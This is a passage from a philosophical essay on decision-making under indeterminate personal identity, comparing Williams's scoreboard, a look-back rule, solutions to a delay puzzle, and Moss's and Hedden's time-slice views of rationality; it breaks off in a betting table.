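Williams replies that the scoreboard and the state of belief can be separate. After Alpha invests, he still regards his survival as indeterminate. The non-survival sharpenings remain part of his state of mind, but they no longer count towards what he may do next. Similarly, a translator with two equally good words for a recurring term uses the same one throughout a book for consistency, without coming to believe that it is better.

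On this interpretation, Alpha's unchanged beliefs and desires determine which whole series of choices are permissible, and the scoreboard only ensures that he ends up with one of them. So it is no objection that the scoreboard changes without evidence. Williams also has a bolder reply, mind-making, on which Alpha forms a new belief when he acts.

The modest reply answers the objection to Narrow, but the scoreboard is still open to Elga's objection to another proposal, called Plan. Under Plan, an agent's beliefs stay the same, but whenever it acts, it also plans to keep its later acts consistent with what it has done. Someone who cares only about money may then have to treat two offers differently even though the offers don't differ in any way that person cares about. Elga denies that past acts can constrain an agent in this way.

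### Remembering what one has turned down

We can also block the buyback without removing any sharpenings. Economists and philosophers often represent incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions, and *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) describes this as the dominant tradition. Alpha's sharpenings provide such a set. He prefers one outcome to another if it is better on every sharpening. If the sharpenings rank the outcomes differently, he neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them.

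Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen have defended rules for agents with incomplete preferences that take into account the options the agent has passed up. A simple version, which we can call the look-back rule, forbids you to choose an option if you have already turned down one you prefer to it. Under this rule, Alpha may not end up with an option that is worse, on every sharpening, than one he turned down.

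Alpha turns down the full party when he invests. Cancelling for 50 dollars would leave him with the mediocre party, which is worse than the full party on every sharpening, so the rule forbids cancelling. Unlike the scoreboard, the rule forbids it even if a coin chose the investment for him, because he could still have sent the broker away.

The rule needs an exception for bad luck. Suppose that Alpha invests, the contract unexpectedly becomes void, and he can choose only between refunds of 50 and 40 dollars. Both leave him worse off than if he had rejected the first offer, so the rule as stated would forbid him to take either. Presumably, the rule should apply only when it allows at least one of his options, so it would not apply here and he should take the 50 dollars.

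To prevent a forgone sure gain, the look-back rule has to count series of choices that Alpha knew he could make among the things he turned down, not just the contract on the table. Suppose Alpha refuses the investment and the broker then offers him the loan. If the rule counts only the investment by itself, worth +15 or −10, he may refuse the loan too, because ending with nothing isn't worse than the investment on every sharpening. But by refusing the investment, he also gave up the chance to sign both contracts and gain 5. If the rule counts this as well, it forbids ending with nothing, so he has to take the loan.

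A simpler rule from economics requires less memory. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) describes Bewley's inertia condition, under which an agent leaves a default option if and only if it prefers the alternative. This rule protects Alpha from the buyback but makes him refuse both the investment and the loan. It also makes his choice depend on the default. He would keep the original contract if someone had already enrolled him in it, but would otherwise turn it down. The look-back rule has no bias towards the default.

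The table compares how the scoreboard and the look-back rule treat the two pairs of offers.

| Series | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega | Scoreboard | Look-back rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invest, then cancel for 50 dollars | +5 | −95 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Investment only | +15 | −10 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Loan only | −10 | +15 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Both investment and loan | +5 | +5 | Forbidden | Allowed |
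| Neither investment nor loan | 0 | 0 | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The scoreboard and the look-back rule disagree only about whether Alpha may sign both the investment and the loan. Under the scoreboard, only survival sharpenings remain once he signs the investment. The loan would reduce his total on these from +15 to +5, so he has to refuse it. Under the look-back rule, he may sign it, because signing both guarantees a gain of 5, and no option he has given up is better than that on every sharpening.

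The two disagree because the scoreboard requires a series to be *best* on at least one sharpening, while the look-back rule requires only that no other series is better on all of them. An option can be second best on every sharpening without any single alternative beating it on all of them. This is true of both the sure gain and the cheap treatment for the borderline patient.

### What the scoreboard gives up

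The disagreement looks more serious with larger sums. In the contracts that together give Alpha a certain 23, the investment costs 1 and pays 25. Signing only the investment gives him 24 if he survives and −1 if he doesn't. Under the scoreboard, he has to refuse the loan once he has signed the investment. He then does better by 1 than if he signed both on the sharpenings where he survives, and worse by 24 on the others.

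The scoreboard can also stop him from taking a profit. Suppose he buys the original contract for 100 dollars and the broker unexpectedly offers 150 to cancel it. If 150 dollars buys a party worth 15 utils, accepting would leave Alpha with +15 or −85, which is 5 better on every sharpening than if he had never dealt with the broker. The look-back rule lets him accept, but the scoreboard requires him to keep the contract because cancelling it would mean giving up riches if he survives.

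Williams can reply that none of this is a determinate loss. Keeping the contract is better than cancelling if Alpha survives, and signing only the investment is better than signing both. Someone who already accepts the ban on compromise shouldn't be surprised that it applies here too.

This reply is less convincing once we add Randomize. If the contracts are the smaller ones and Alpha survives on half of the sharpenings, the scoreboard has him sign only the investment half of the time and only the loan the other half. His average gain is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × (−10) = 2.5 if he survives, and the same if he doesn't. Signing both contracts every time would give him 5 either way. So before his first choice, he can see that always signing both is better on average on every sharpening. The same is true whenever he survives on more than 40 but less than 60 per cent of the sharpenings.

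One possible defence of Williams uses *Negative Dominance*, a principle from the literature on incomplete preferences. In the sense used in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, the principle allows you to prefer one gamble to another only if you prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. (*Classicism and Indeterminacy* uses the same name for a different principle.) Alpha doesn't prefer the certain 5 from signing both to the investment alone, because the investment is better if he survives, or to the loan alone, because the loan is better if he doesn't. So under this principle, he shouldn't prefer signing both to choosing one of them at random, whatever the averages are.

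This wouldn't rescue the original Randomize from the buyback, where Alpha may invest and cancel, even though he determinately prefers rejecting the broker's first offer. The principle therefore separates the buyback from the investment and loan, where he can't end up with something he determinately disprefers.

But Williams calculates expected utilities on each sharpening, and to use Negative Dominance he would have to give up comparing gambles by whether one does better on every sharpening. That method satisfies Independence, the standard axiom that mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change which one you prefer. The paper shows that Negative Dominance conflicts with Independence if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes. On Williams's calculations, an even gamble between the investment and the loan is worth 2.5 on every sharpening, so it is better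 than nothing, although neither contract alone is determinately better than nothing.

The problem comes from leaving intermediate weights out of Alpha's state of mind, not from keeping a record. If we put them all back, signing the investment removes every weight below 0.4 and signing the loan removes every weight above 0.6, so he may sign both on any weight in between. If he refuses the investment, only weights up to 0.4 remain, and on all of these he has to take the loan. So the scoreboard, like the look-back rule, forbids only signing neither.

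With these weights, the scoreboard also prevents a small change in weight from costing Alpha money. If he invests in the original contract, only weights of at least 0.1 remain, so he can't later cancel on the basis of a weight of 0.04. He doesn't have to settle on an exact weight to get this protection. But Williams can accept this solution only if he also accepts weights that he considers wrong on every sharpening.

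Even apart from sure gains, the original scoreboard lets small decisions have large consequences. Suppose Alpha turns down a contract with a modest prize, and someone then offers him a dollar to let Omega be tortured. Only the sharpenings on which Alpha doesn't survive remain. On these, someone else would feel the pain, and Alpha is entirely selfish, so he is now *required* to take the dollar. If he had never been offered the contract, Caprice would have let him refuse the dollar. The look-back rule lets him refuse it even after turning down the contract, since keeping Omega safe is much better if he survives, and he hasn't given up anything that would have been better on every sharpening.

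This may be too much consistency for an account that began with an inconstant Alpha. Suppose he can buy the same contract on Monday and again on Tuesday, and that the values add up. Compared with refusing both times, buying once is worth +90 if he survives and −10 if he doesn't, while buying twice is worth +180 or −20. No available series is better on every sharpening than buying once, so the look-back rule allows it, but the scoreboard requires him to buy both or neither. Williams accepts that coordination removes Alpha's inconstancy over time. The inconstancy would show up only among duplicates of Alpha, or if someone wiped his memory between trials.

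How consistent Alpha's choices must be also depends on how long the record lasts. Williams draws on Stewart Shapiro's account of vague language, in which a score evolves within a conversation, and he speaks of the period during which Alpha's own score evolves. If that period ends before the broker returns, the non-survival sharpenings are available again and Alpha may accept the buyback. If it never ends, his first small purchase fixes how he must treat Omega in every later choice. The record should presumably last at least until he can no longer cancel the contract. A similar question arises for the look-back rule, about how long he must remember what he turned down, but remembering it only stops him from ending with something determinately worse.

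### Keeping to a plan

Rules of this sort resemble resolute choice, a view defended by David Gauthier and Edward McClennen. On this view, a rational agent must sometimes carry out an earlier plan even when doing so does little to serve its desires at the time. Defenders of the view point out that people who keep to their plans can satisfy their desires better than people who reconsider at every step.

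The toxin puzzle, which Gauthier has discussed, shows how demanding this can be. Someone will pay you a large sum tonight if you sincerely intend to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you ill for a day. You keep the money whether or not you drink. Tomorrow you will have every reason not to drink it, and if you foresee this, you may be unable to form the intention that earns the money. A resolute chooser forms the intention, takes the money and drinks the toxin.

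Elga objects that if you don't mind breaking a plan, it is mysterious why the fact that an act breaks one should count against it. He thinks a basic rule against breaking plans is about as plausible as a basic rule against breaking mirrors. He also cites Michael Bratman's version of an old objection to rule utilitarianism, that following a rule when it no longer serves its purpose is a kind of rule worship. McClennen and Laura DeHelian have replied in defense of the resolute chooser, and Elga doesn't claim to settle the debate.

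Alpha needs less resolve than someone facing the toxin, who has to choose to drink it even though they would clearly rather not. Keeping the contract is still best for Alpha if he survives, so refusing to cancel isn't worse by all his present standards, and Caprice would also have allowed it. The scoreboard and the look-back rule limit him to some of the acts he could already defend. So one can reject resolute choice in its demanding form and still think that Alpha should honour his first signature.

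Alpha also doesn't need a plan before the first offer. Unlike a resolute chooser, who decides on a course of action and keeps to it, he can invest without having thought about a buyback. The record determines what he does when the broker returns. But this works only if his first act fits one answer about his survival better than the others. An act that is acceptable on every sharpening rules none of them out, so Alpha then knows only the odds of what he will choose next.

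## The delay puzzle

An Alpha who follows Randomize can know the odds of his next choice without knowing what he will choose, which makes it hard for him to work out whether to delay a choice. Elga raised this problem in a commentary on an early version of Williams's paper. Elga's two bets on the weather challenged imprecise credences in general, but this case challenges Randomize specifically. Williams spends the last third of the published paper answering it.

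### Being paid to wait

The broker makes Alpha the original offer, with a third option. Alpha can invest, reject, or take a few extra dollars, worth 1 util, and face the same choice again in five minutes, when he can't delay any longer. Waiting seems the obvious choice, since Alpha can still invest or reject afterwards and will be slightly richer either way.

Now suppose the sharpenings are evenly split. Alpha knows that he follows Randomize, so he expects an even chance of investing if he waits. If he survives, waiting is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 56. If he doesn't, it is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × (−90) + 1 = −94.

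| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest now | +100 | −100 |
| Reject now | +10 | −90 |
| Wait | +56 | −94 |

If Alpha survives, waiting is 44 worse than investing at once, because he may turn down the riches. If he doesn't survive, waiting is 4 worse than rejecting at once, because he may pay for somebody else's riches. Waiting is second best either way, so Caprice forbids it.

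This doesn't depend much on the numbers. With an even split, waiting is best on the non-survival sharpenings only if the broker pays Alpha more than 5 utils to wait, so Alpha has to turn down any smaller payment. With a payment of 1 util, Caprice forbids waiting whenever Alpha's chance of investing later is between 10 and about 99 per cent.

We get the opposite verdict if we judge whole series of choices. If Alpha survives, his best series is to wait and then invest, worth +101. If he doesn't, his best series is to wait and then reject, worth −89. Every series that is best on some sharpening begins with waiting, so Alpha can complete a permissible series only by starting with an act that Caprice forbids. Williams says this is "not something I can live with in a theory of decision".

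The scoreboard, which records the sharpenings still live, doesn't help. All of them are live when the broker makes the offer. Waiting is best on none of them, so if Alpha waits anyway, none stays live and he has nothing to guide his second choice.

A plausible comparison supports each verdict. Waiting makes Alpha 1 util better off if we hold fixed what he eventually does. But if we hold fixed whether he survives, waiting is worse than the best immediate act, since he may not choose that act later. An Alpha who follows Randomize, however, isn't sure to choose it now either. If he immediately chooses at random between investing and rejecting, his expected utility is 55 if he survives and −95 if he doesn't. Waiting adds 1 in both cases. So before he has made up his mind, he has a good reason to take the money and wait.

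One could still follow Seidenfeld, whose example resembles Elga's, and accept that a rational agent may take the worse path. Williams thinks Alpha should wait, and offers four ways to get this result.

### Planning the second choice now

Perhaps we have described Alpha's options too coarsely. He can decide now what he will do at the second choice in five minutes, so he has four options.

| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
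|---|---|---|
| Invest now | +100 | −100 |
| Reject now | +10 | −90 |
| Wait, then invest | +101 | −99 |
| Wait, then reject | +11 | −89 |

Waiting and then investing is best if he survives, and waiting and then rejecting is best if he doesn't. Caprice permits only these two plans, so he waits.

One might worry that we could make almost any gamble look good by describing the options finely enough. Suppose you can gamble on hitting a bullseye with one dart, and someone will torture you if you miss. "Take the gamble and hit the bullseye" would be a fine option, but you don't have it if you are bad at darts. Williams suggests that decision theory may be about which intentions to form. A bad player who knows their limits can't intend to hit the bullseye, but Alpha can intend to invest five minutes from now, even though he can't guarantee that he will follow through.

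On this answer, Alpha gets the payment, but he no longer really postpones anything. Planning to wait and then invest is best only on the survival sharpenings, so under the scoreboard, making that plan removes the other sharpenings and settles the question before the five minutes begin.

Williams is sympathetic to this answer but thinks it doesn't go far enough, because the second choice might depend on events that nobody would plan for. To put figures on his variation, suppose Alpha gets 1 util for waiting, but the broker has only an even chance of coming back. If the broker does come back, he offers riches worth 200 utils instead of 100; otherwise, Alpha has his party.

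Alpha might expect to choose at random if the broker returns. Waiting is then worth 58.5 if he survives and −91.5 if he doesn't, so Caprice forbids it again. But planning to accept the better offer is worth 106 if he survives, and planning to refuse it is worth −89 if he doesn't. In each case, the plan is worth more than anything he can do immediately, so he should wait.

We can reach this verdict by describing Alpha's options more finely only if we suppose that he has a plan for the event that brings the broker back. Williams points out that this event could be as strange as a vote of the United Nations in special session, and we could add any number of other events. An agent who chose among plans covering them all would be choosing a hyperplan, which Williams thinks ordinary people cannot do.

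### Following a plan one step at a time

The second answer uses hyperplans without requiring Alpha to adopt one. An act is permissible if it is the next step of the best hyperplan for at least one live sharpening.

| | Best plan if Alpha is Omega | Best plan if Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | Wait | Wait |
| Second choice | Invest | Reject |
| Total | +101 | −89 |

Both plans begin with waiting, so Alpha may only wait. Because waiting fits both plans, it doesn't remove any sharpenings. In five minutes he may still choose either way, so here he really does postpone the decision. He also doesn't change his mind, because the scoreboard only records which acts fit together. Williams calls this incremental hyperplanning and thinks it could be a stable position.

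The drawback is that Alpha's reason for waiting is peculiar. We usually explain what people do by what they believe, what they want and what they can do now. Alpha has to say that he is waiting because waiting is part of a plan he hasn't adopted and may not follow. He also has to dismiss the calculation that gave 56 and −94, although it uses only his own beliefs and desires. Williams finds it "terribly unsatisfying" just to declare such reasoning out of place.

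The answer is also hard to reconcile with Williams's warning that an adviser shouldn't recommend one step of an excellent plan without some assurance about the later steps. If Alpha survives, waiting is excellent provided he later invests, but he has only an even chance of doing so. If he survives and rejects, he ends up 89 worse off than if he had invested at once. Williams could reply that whichever Alpha does, the finished series will be best on some sharpening, so he can't suffer a determinate loss. This is true, but it doesn't explain why someone reasoning from the assumption that he survives should be content to run the risk.

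### Calculating as if one will choose correctly

The third answer is an attempt to reach the same verdict with an ordinary decision table. Alpha gives himself an even chance of investing later because he accepts something like David Lewis's Principal Principle, which is roughly the rule that your credence in an outcome should match its known chance. But credence and chance need not match once you suppose that the outcome occurs. Your credence in heads is 1 on the supposition that a fair coin will land heads, even though the chance of heads is one half.

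So for each sharpening, we suppose that Alpha will later do what is best on that sharpening, and we calculate the value of waiting on that supposition. If he survives, it is 1 × 100 + 0 × 10 + 1 = 101. If he doesn't, it is 0 × (−100) + 1 × (−90) + 1 = −89. (The published table has 0 × 0 instead of 0 × 10, which doesn't affect the total.)

| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest now | +100 | −100 |
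| Reject now | +10 | −90 |
| Wait | +101 | −89 |

Waiting is now best in both columns. The method also works when the broker may not come back. It assigns waiting the values 106 and −89, and Alpha doesn't need to have planned for either case.

However, it is hard to see why Alpha should calculate with a probability of 1 when he thinks the probability is one half. Williams mentions a precedent in Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, where you evaluate an act by how likely its outcomes are if you perform it, whether or not you expect to. But there you are deciding whether to perform that act. Alpha isn't yet deciding whether to invest five minutes from now, and he has a well-founded estimate of how likely he is to do so.

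Williams grants that the precedent offers little support. The best defence he can see is that the calculation is a convenient way to get the hyperplans' verdicts. In that case, the third answer depends on the second and treats ordinary reasoning about one's later choices as a mistake to be corrected.

### Mind-making

Mind-making, Williams's fourth answer, keeps the original three options and the usual method of calculation, but changes what Alpha believes about himself. It starts from the standard assumption that people who face a series of choices know they will stay rational. Accepting money to wait makes sense only under some assumption of this kind, since it wouldn't be worth taking a few dollars to postpone a decision if you were likely to go crazy in the meantime and choose the wrong thing.

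If being rational only means choosing a permissible option with the right odds, Alpha still doesn't know whether he will invest. Williams proposes a stronger reading. He supposes that if it is indeterminate whether Alpha is Omega, it is also indeterminate whether Alpha ought to believe that he is, and therefore which act is rational. On the survival sharpenings, rationality will in five minutes require Alpha to invest, and since he is certain that he will be rational, he is certain that he will invest. On the non-survival sharpenings, the same reasoning makes him certain that he will reject the investment.

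Waiting is then worth +101 or −89, as under the third answer, but these are now Alpha's actual expectations. The table shows how confident he is that he will invest if he waits.

| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elga's puzzle | 0.5 | 0.5 | +56 or −94 |
| Third answer | 0.5, but calculates with 1 | 0.5, but calculates with 0 | +101 or −89 |
| Mind-making | 1 | 0 | +101 or −89 |

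These credences don't match the known chance of one half. Williams replies that Lewis already allowed exceptions for people with information about how a chance process will turn out, and that Alpha's assumption about his own rationality includes such information.

A stranger consequence is that Alpha becomes uncertain about precise matters. Williams originally gave him one settled credence in each arrangement of particles and used the sharpenings only to describe those arrangements. Now Alpha is certain on some sharpenings that his hand will sign the contract, and certain on others that it won't. He is also fully confident that he will act rationally, while knowing that this may be indeterminate. Williams acknowledges that one might doubt whether this combination of beliefs is permissible.

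The assumption of rationality also has to fit what Alpha has already done. Suppose he invests. On the non-survival sharpenings, investing was irrational, and he knows he invested. He would then be certain that he will always act rationally in future, although on those sharpenings he has just acted irrationally. Williams could restrict the assumption to future choices, but he thinks this would be ad hoc.

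Instead, he proposes that the scoreboard records a real change of belief. When Alpha invests, the non-survival sharpenings drop out of his state of mind, and he has acted rationally on all those that remain. He now believes that he will survive. He knows that he could just as well have formed the opposite belief, but he had to choose, and he formed this one by choosing.

This lets Williams reply directly to Elga's objection that an agent shouldn't change its beliefs without evidence. Alpha's evidence is the fact that he invested. If he is certain that he acts rationally, that fact rules out every sharpening on which investing was irrational.

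The reply wouldn't help someone who became confident of rain by putting on a poncho. A rational person can wear a poncho on a day that stays dry, so they can't learn anything about the weather from knowing that the act was rational. Alpha already knows all the facts about the Cabinet, which makes it more plausible that what he ought to believe depends directly on whether he is Omega. Still, his evidence is only as good as his assumption that he acts rationally, and he knows that he chose arbitrarily.

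Williams is attracted to mind-making but doesn't want the interest of his framework to depend on it, so he keeps incremental hyperplanning as an alternative. He returns to mind-making in *Indeterminate Oughts*, with the example of someone who said something to Mary at a party that may or may not have amounted to a promise to vote for her. On his account, when you make up your mind to vote for Mary, you judge that what you said counts as a promise and resolve to act on that judgement in future, which is more than picking one of two equally good options.

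### Objections to trusting one's later choice

Caprice originally forbade Alpha to wait, but with Mind-making he has to wait, however small the payment. Williams would welcome this, since he thinks that whatever Alpha ends up doing, he could have got a better deal by waiting. But suppose Alpha is inclined to invest and knows that he often changes his mind. Signing at once would be a sensible way to make sure he invests. Yet if he is certain on every sharpening that he will later choose correctly, he can't count this as a reason to sign at once.

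Mind-making also requires Alpha to ignore evidence that he vacillates. An Alpha who keeps to the scoreboard won't have a record of vacillating over this question, since his first choice settles the later ones. But he could get evidence from others. Suppose he watches a hundred duplicates of himself wait five minutes and then choose, and about half of them invest. On the survival sharpenings, about half of them chose wrongly. He has no reason to think that he differs from them, but Mind-making requires him to be certain that he will choose correctly.

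Alpha would even have to bet at any odds on his own correctness. Suppose a bet gains him 1 util if his later choice is right and loses him 1,000 if it is wrong. (We can ignore how the bet would be settled.) On every sharpening he is certain that he will choose correctly, so the bet looks like a sure gain, and Caprice requires him to take it. But he knows he has an even chance of choosing either way. If he used that chance to calculate the bet's value, it would be −499.5 utils on every sharpening.

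The ignored evidence and the reckless bet seem more serious than the compulsory delay, because they are problems whether or not we think Alpha should wait. Assuming that an agent will follow the correct rule is a reasonable idealisation, but Williams has to assume much more. Even if Alpha follows Randomize perfectly, he will do the wrong thing half of the time on the survival sharpenings. To be certain that he won't, he has to be certain about the outcome of a process he knows is random. Lewis's exceptions are for people who have information about such an outcome, and Alpha has only an assumption.

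Williams's later account in *Indeterminate Oughts* makes the assumption harder to defend. He explains there why people feel uneasy about arbitrary judgements of this kind. After making one, you think you did the right thing, but you also know that you used an unreliable process that could easily have led you to do the opposite. He compares the process to an unreliable coffee machine, which can still make great coffee on occasion. He adds that a moral agent will avoid such decisions where it can. If Alpha knows after using the process that it is unreliable, he presumably knows this beforehand too, so he shouldn't be certain that it will get the right result in five minutes.

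### Waiting on an intermediate weight

If Alpha can act on weights between 0 and 1, as Moss's revised rule allows, he can permissibly wait without being certain of what he will do later. Suppose he gives survival a weight *p* and expects an even chance of investing after the delay. Investing now is worth −100 + 200*p*, rejecting now is worth −90 + 100*p*, and waiting is worth −94 + 150*p*. Waiting beats rejecting if *p* is above 0.08, and it beats investing if *p* is below 0.12. The revised rule therefore permits waiting, because waiting is best for any weight between 0.08 and 0.12.

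These weights are close to 0.1, where investing and rejecting are equally good. At exactly 0.1, both are worth −80 and waiting is worth −79, because Alpha gains the payment and loses nothing by leaving the choice between investing and rejecting to chance. The revised rule therefore permits him to wait in exchange for any payment, however small, whatever his odds of investing later.

The revised rule doesn't require him to wait, however. If he uses a weight of 0.5 and still expects to choose at random later, investing now is worth 0 and waiting is worth −19, so he may invest at once. This seems right for someone who thinks he is unreliable. If he is confident that he will still be using a weight of 0.5 in five minutes, he can foresee that he will invest then. Waiting is then worth 1, so on that weight he should wait.

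The revised rule still partly conflicts with judging whole series. Applied to the first choice alone, it lets Alpha invest or reject at once, but for every weight, the best whole series begins with waiting. However, Alpha no longer has to do something forbidden to complete a permissible series. Williams can't solve the puzzle this way, because he thinks intermediate weights are wrong on every sharpening.

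### The coin-flip offer

Now suppose the broker replaces the delay with a coin. Alpha can invest, reject, or receive an extra util for leaving the choice to a fair coin toss.

| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest now | +100 | −100 |
| Reject now | +10 | −90 |
| Let the coin decide | +56 | −94 |

The coin gives the same outcomes with the same chances as waiting and choosing at random. But none of the four answers applies to it, because Alpha has no later choice to make. He can't plan what the coin will do or assume that it will be rational. Williams therefore says that Caprice forbids using the coin.

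If Alpha has to choose between the coin and the delay, he has to take the delay. Under the last three answers, waiting is worth +101 or −89, which is 45 better than the coin if he survives and 5 better if he doesn't. (The published table gives +100 and −90 for waiting, which leaves out the extra util.) Even if the broker pays 5 utils for the coin and still only 1 for waiting, the coin is worth just 60 or −90, so Alpha still has to wait. But if he chooses at random after waiting, he can expect only 56 or −94, which is 4 less than the coin would have given him on every sharpening.

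Williams explains the difference by saying that when Alpha lets a coin decide, he hasn't made up his mind about whether he survives. The scoreboard therefore doesn't protect him from the buyback. If he follows Randomize when the broker offers to cancel, his chance of a determinate loss is one in four, compared with zero if he chose for himself.

This is a good reason to prefer the delay if the broker may come back with a buyback, but a weak one if Alpha knows that this is the last offer he will get. Whether he has made up his mind then makes no practical difference, yet the delay still counts as 45 utils better on the survival sharpenings. Under mind-making, this advantage comes entirely from his certainty that he will choose correctly, when he knows that the coin has only an even chance of doing so. Williams sees no argument that this result is wrong and regards it as a strong prediction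 of his model. But someone who finds that certainty unreasonable will think that Alpha is overconfident here too. With intermediate weights, the coin and the delay are equally good if Alpha expects to choose at random, and he may take either on any weight between 0.08 and 0.12.

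## Whether a rational agent must stay in step with its earlier choices

The scoreboard protects Alpha from the buyback only if a contract he signed an hour ago can limit what he may sign now. Moss (2015) denies that a past contract can do this in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*. So on her view, Alpha can be rational and still invest, cancel and lose the money.

### Rationality at a moment

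Moss's position is a form of time-slice rationality, on which we assess a person's rationality moment by moment. A time-slice is the person at one moment. On one version of the view, what is rational for you now depends only on your present mental states. On the other, no norm of rationality gives special weight to your own past or future. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden defends similar claims about belief under the names Synchronicity and Impartiality.

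On the first version, your past can still matter, but only through traces such as memories. On the second, what you remember about yourself counts in the same way as what you know about anyone else.

Hedden considers an apparent counterexample to this view. Fickle Frank, a physicist, accepts one interpretation of quantum mechanics at breakfast, another by mid-morning and a third at lunch, all without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational in a way that a group of physicists who disagree with one another does not. Hedden replies that the physicists may disagree only because they have different evidence. If they all had the same evidence, as Frank does throughout the day, they too ought to agree.

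Hedden's main argument comes from puzzle cases about personal identity. Suppose a machine destroys a traveller and builds an exact duplicate in another city. We can work out what the duplicate ought to believe about physics from its evidence, without knowing whether it is the traveller. Hedden concludes that norms of rationality shouldn't mention identity over time at all. The Cabinet is such a case, so if a rule limits your choices by your own earlier acts, it will sometimes be unsettled whether the earlier acts were yours.

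### Liberal and Restrictive

Moss compares two rules for a series of choices. Liberal applies the Caprice test to each choice regardless of one's earlier acts. Restrictive requires each act to be best on some sharpening on which all one's earlier acts were also best. When the broker returns with 50 dollars, Alpha may cancel the contract under Liberal but must keep it under Restrictive.

Restrictive conflicts with the first version of time-slice rationality because two people can have the same mental states but different histories. Suppose Alpha chose to invest, while his double received the same contract as a gift but falsely remembers choosing it. When the broker returns, their mental states are exactly alike, yet Restrictive allows only the double to cancel.

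The rule could instead refer to the acts an agent remembers. Alpha and his double must then both keep the contract, and the conflict with the first version disappears. But the conflict with the second version remains, because Alpha's memory of signing limits what he may do, while his memory of watching a friend sign an identical contract doesn't.

Mind-making does not seem to avoid the problem. If, when he invested, Alpha came to believe that he survives, then Caprice forbids him to cancel, even if it applies only to his present state of mind. But he formed that belief arbitrarily, and nothing in his present state seems to stop him from dropping it just as arbitrarily.

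Hedden considers a norm that could help, which forbids being disposed, at any given time, to abandon your present opinions for others. But people don't always act as they are disposed to, so Alpha could lack this disposition and might still drop the belief without violating the norm. Hedden prefers Uniqueness, the claim that any body of evidence makes exactly one state of belief rational. He also thinks that a rational believer should never go beyond the evidence, and that if several probability functions fit it equally well, one should have an imprecise credence that includes them all. Alpha's state of belief then stays the same between the offers, since he learns nothing between them. But that state includes both answers about his survival, so under Caprice he is still permitted to invest and cancel.

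*Time-slice epistemology for Bayesians* (Cassell 2025) examines the general strategy behind such proposals, that of finding rules for single moments that mimic norms about change over time. The strategy is more likely to work for beliefs than for Alpha's choices, because good evidence can keep a person's beliefs steady without any rule about the past, but Alpha's evidence doesn't favour either signature.

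### Moss's case for switching

We already let people switch between equally good options for no reason. If you have decided on one of two identical cakes, you may take the other instead. Moss thinks an agent who is torn between sharpenings may switch just as freely.

But an agent can't lose money in this way when options are tied. Suppose the contract and the full party were equally good for Alpha, at 10 utils each. He could choose either, but he could not then swap the contract for a mediocre party worth only 5. The losing swap in the buyback is possible only because the sharpenings disagree about the contract. So the comparison with ties supports a right to switch, but not at a loss.

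Moss also holds that a past act is not in itself a reason to do anything. This has some of the appeal of the advice to ignore sunk costs. If a film bores you, the price of the ticket is no reason to stay. A defender of Restrictive can reply that your present preferences favour leaving the film, while Alpha's present preferences favour neither keeping nor cancelling. This reply shows that Restrictive is less demanding than a rule to honour sunk costs, but it doesn't explain why past acts should decide the matter when present reasons don't.

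Her remaining argument draws on how we treat people who are deeply torn. Jean-Paul Sartre's student has to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. Moss imagines him changing his mind on a train, when he has already begun to carry out his choice. In another of her cases, a wildfire is about to destroy a friend's photographs and manuscripts. We would not think badly of somebody who changed course in either situation.

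Suppose that in the wildfire case the friend has room and time to save either all the photographs or all the manuscripts. The friend loads the photographs, unloads them, and then has time to pack only half the manuscripts. This is determinately worse than packing the manuscripts from the start. The case has the same structure as the buyback, with the photographs in place of the contract and half the manuscripts in place of the mediocre party.

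### What an excuse establishes

Most of us would comfort this friend, and it would be cruel to complain about the missing half. But we may be excusing a mistake, as we excuse an exhausted nurse who misreads a label. So our reaction fits the view that the switch was irrational but understandable just as well as it fits Liberal.

We can try to separate the two by removing the pressure and putting Alpha in a comfortable office with a free afternoon. He invests and then cancels for half the price, ten times in all. Few people would feel much sympathy by the end, although each signature passes the Caprice test just as the first did. This suggests that the fire and the fear explain much of our leniency.

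Advice is better evidence for Moss's view than excuses are. If the student telephoned from a station halfway through the journey and said he was no longer sure, it would be odd to tell him that he had to go on because he had already set out. A friend would more likely talk the whole question over with him again. Yet if he goes home, he will be with his mother but will have lost a train fare and a day, which is determinately worse than never having left. If the friend's attitude is right, some determinate losses are acceptable.

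The loss in that case is tiny compared with what is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* uses a harder case from the philosopher John Broome. God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac, and we assume that obeying God and saving Isaac are such different values that neither option is better, nor are they equally good. Suppose Abraham takes Isaac to the mountain and then turns back. Isaac lives, but he now knows what his father was prepared to do, and both would have been better off staying at home. Here too we would hardly urge Abraham to go through with the sacrifice, but Restrictive requires him to if setting out was best only on the sharpenings that favour obedience.

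### Selves that fail to coordinate

Defenders of time-slice rationality can also explain why a determinate loss need not involve a mistake by comparing it to the losses that groups of people often suffer. David Christensen made the point with two people who disagree. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if it rains. Someone who is 70 per cent confident of rain will pay 65 cents for it, and someone who is 30 per cent confident will sell one for 35 cents. A bookmaker who buys from the second person and sells to the first makes 30 cents whether or not it rains. The two people together lose 30 cents, though neither has done anything foolish.

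Hedden applies this to a person whose opinions change. Suppose you are now 50 per cent confident of E and 75 per cent confident of H given E, but if you learn E you will be only 65 per cent confident of H. A bookmaker can offer you the following bets, adding a cent each time as an inducement.

| | When offered | E and H | E but not H | Not E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Now | +25 | −75 | 0 |
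| Bet 2 | Now | +5 | +5 | −5 |
| Bet 3 | Only if you learn E | −35 | +65 | not offered |
| Total | | −5 | −5 | −5 |

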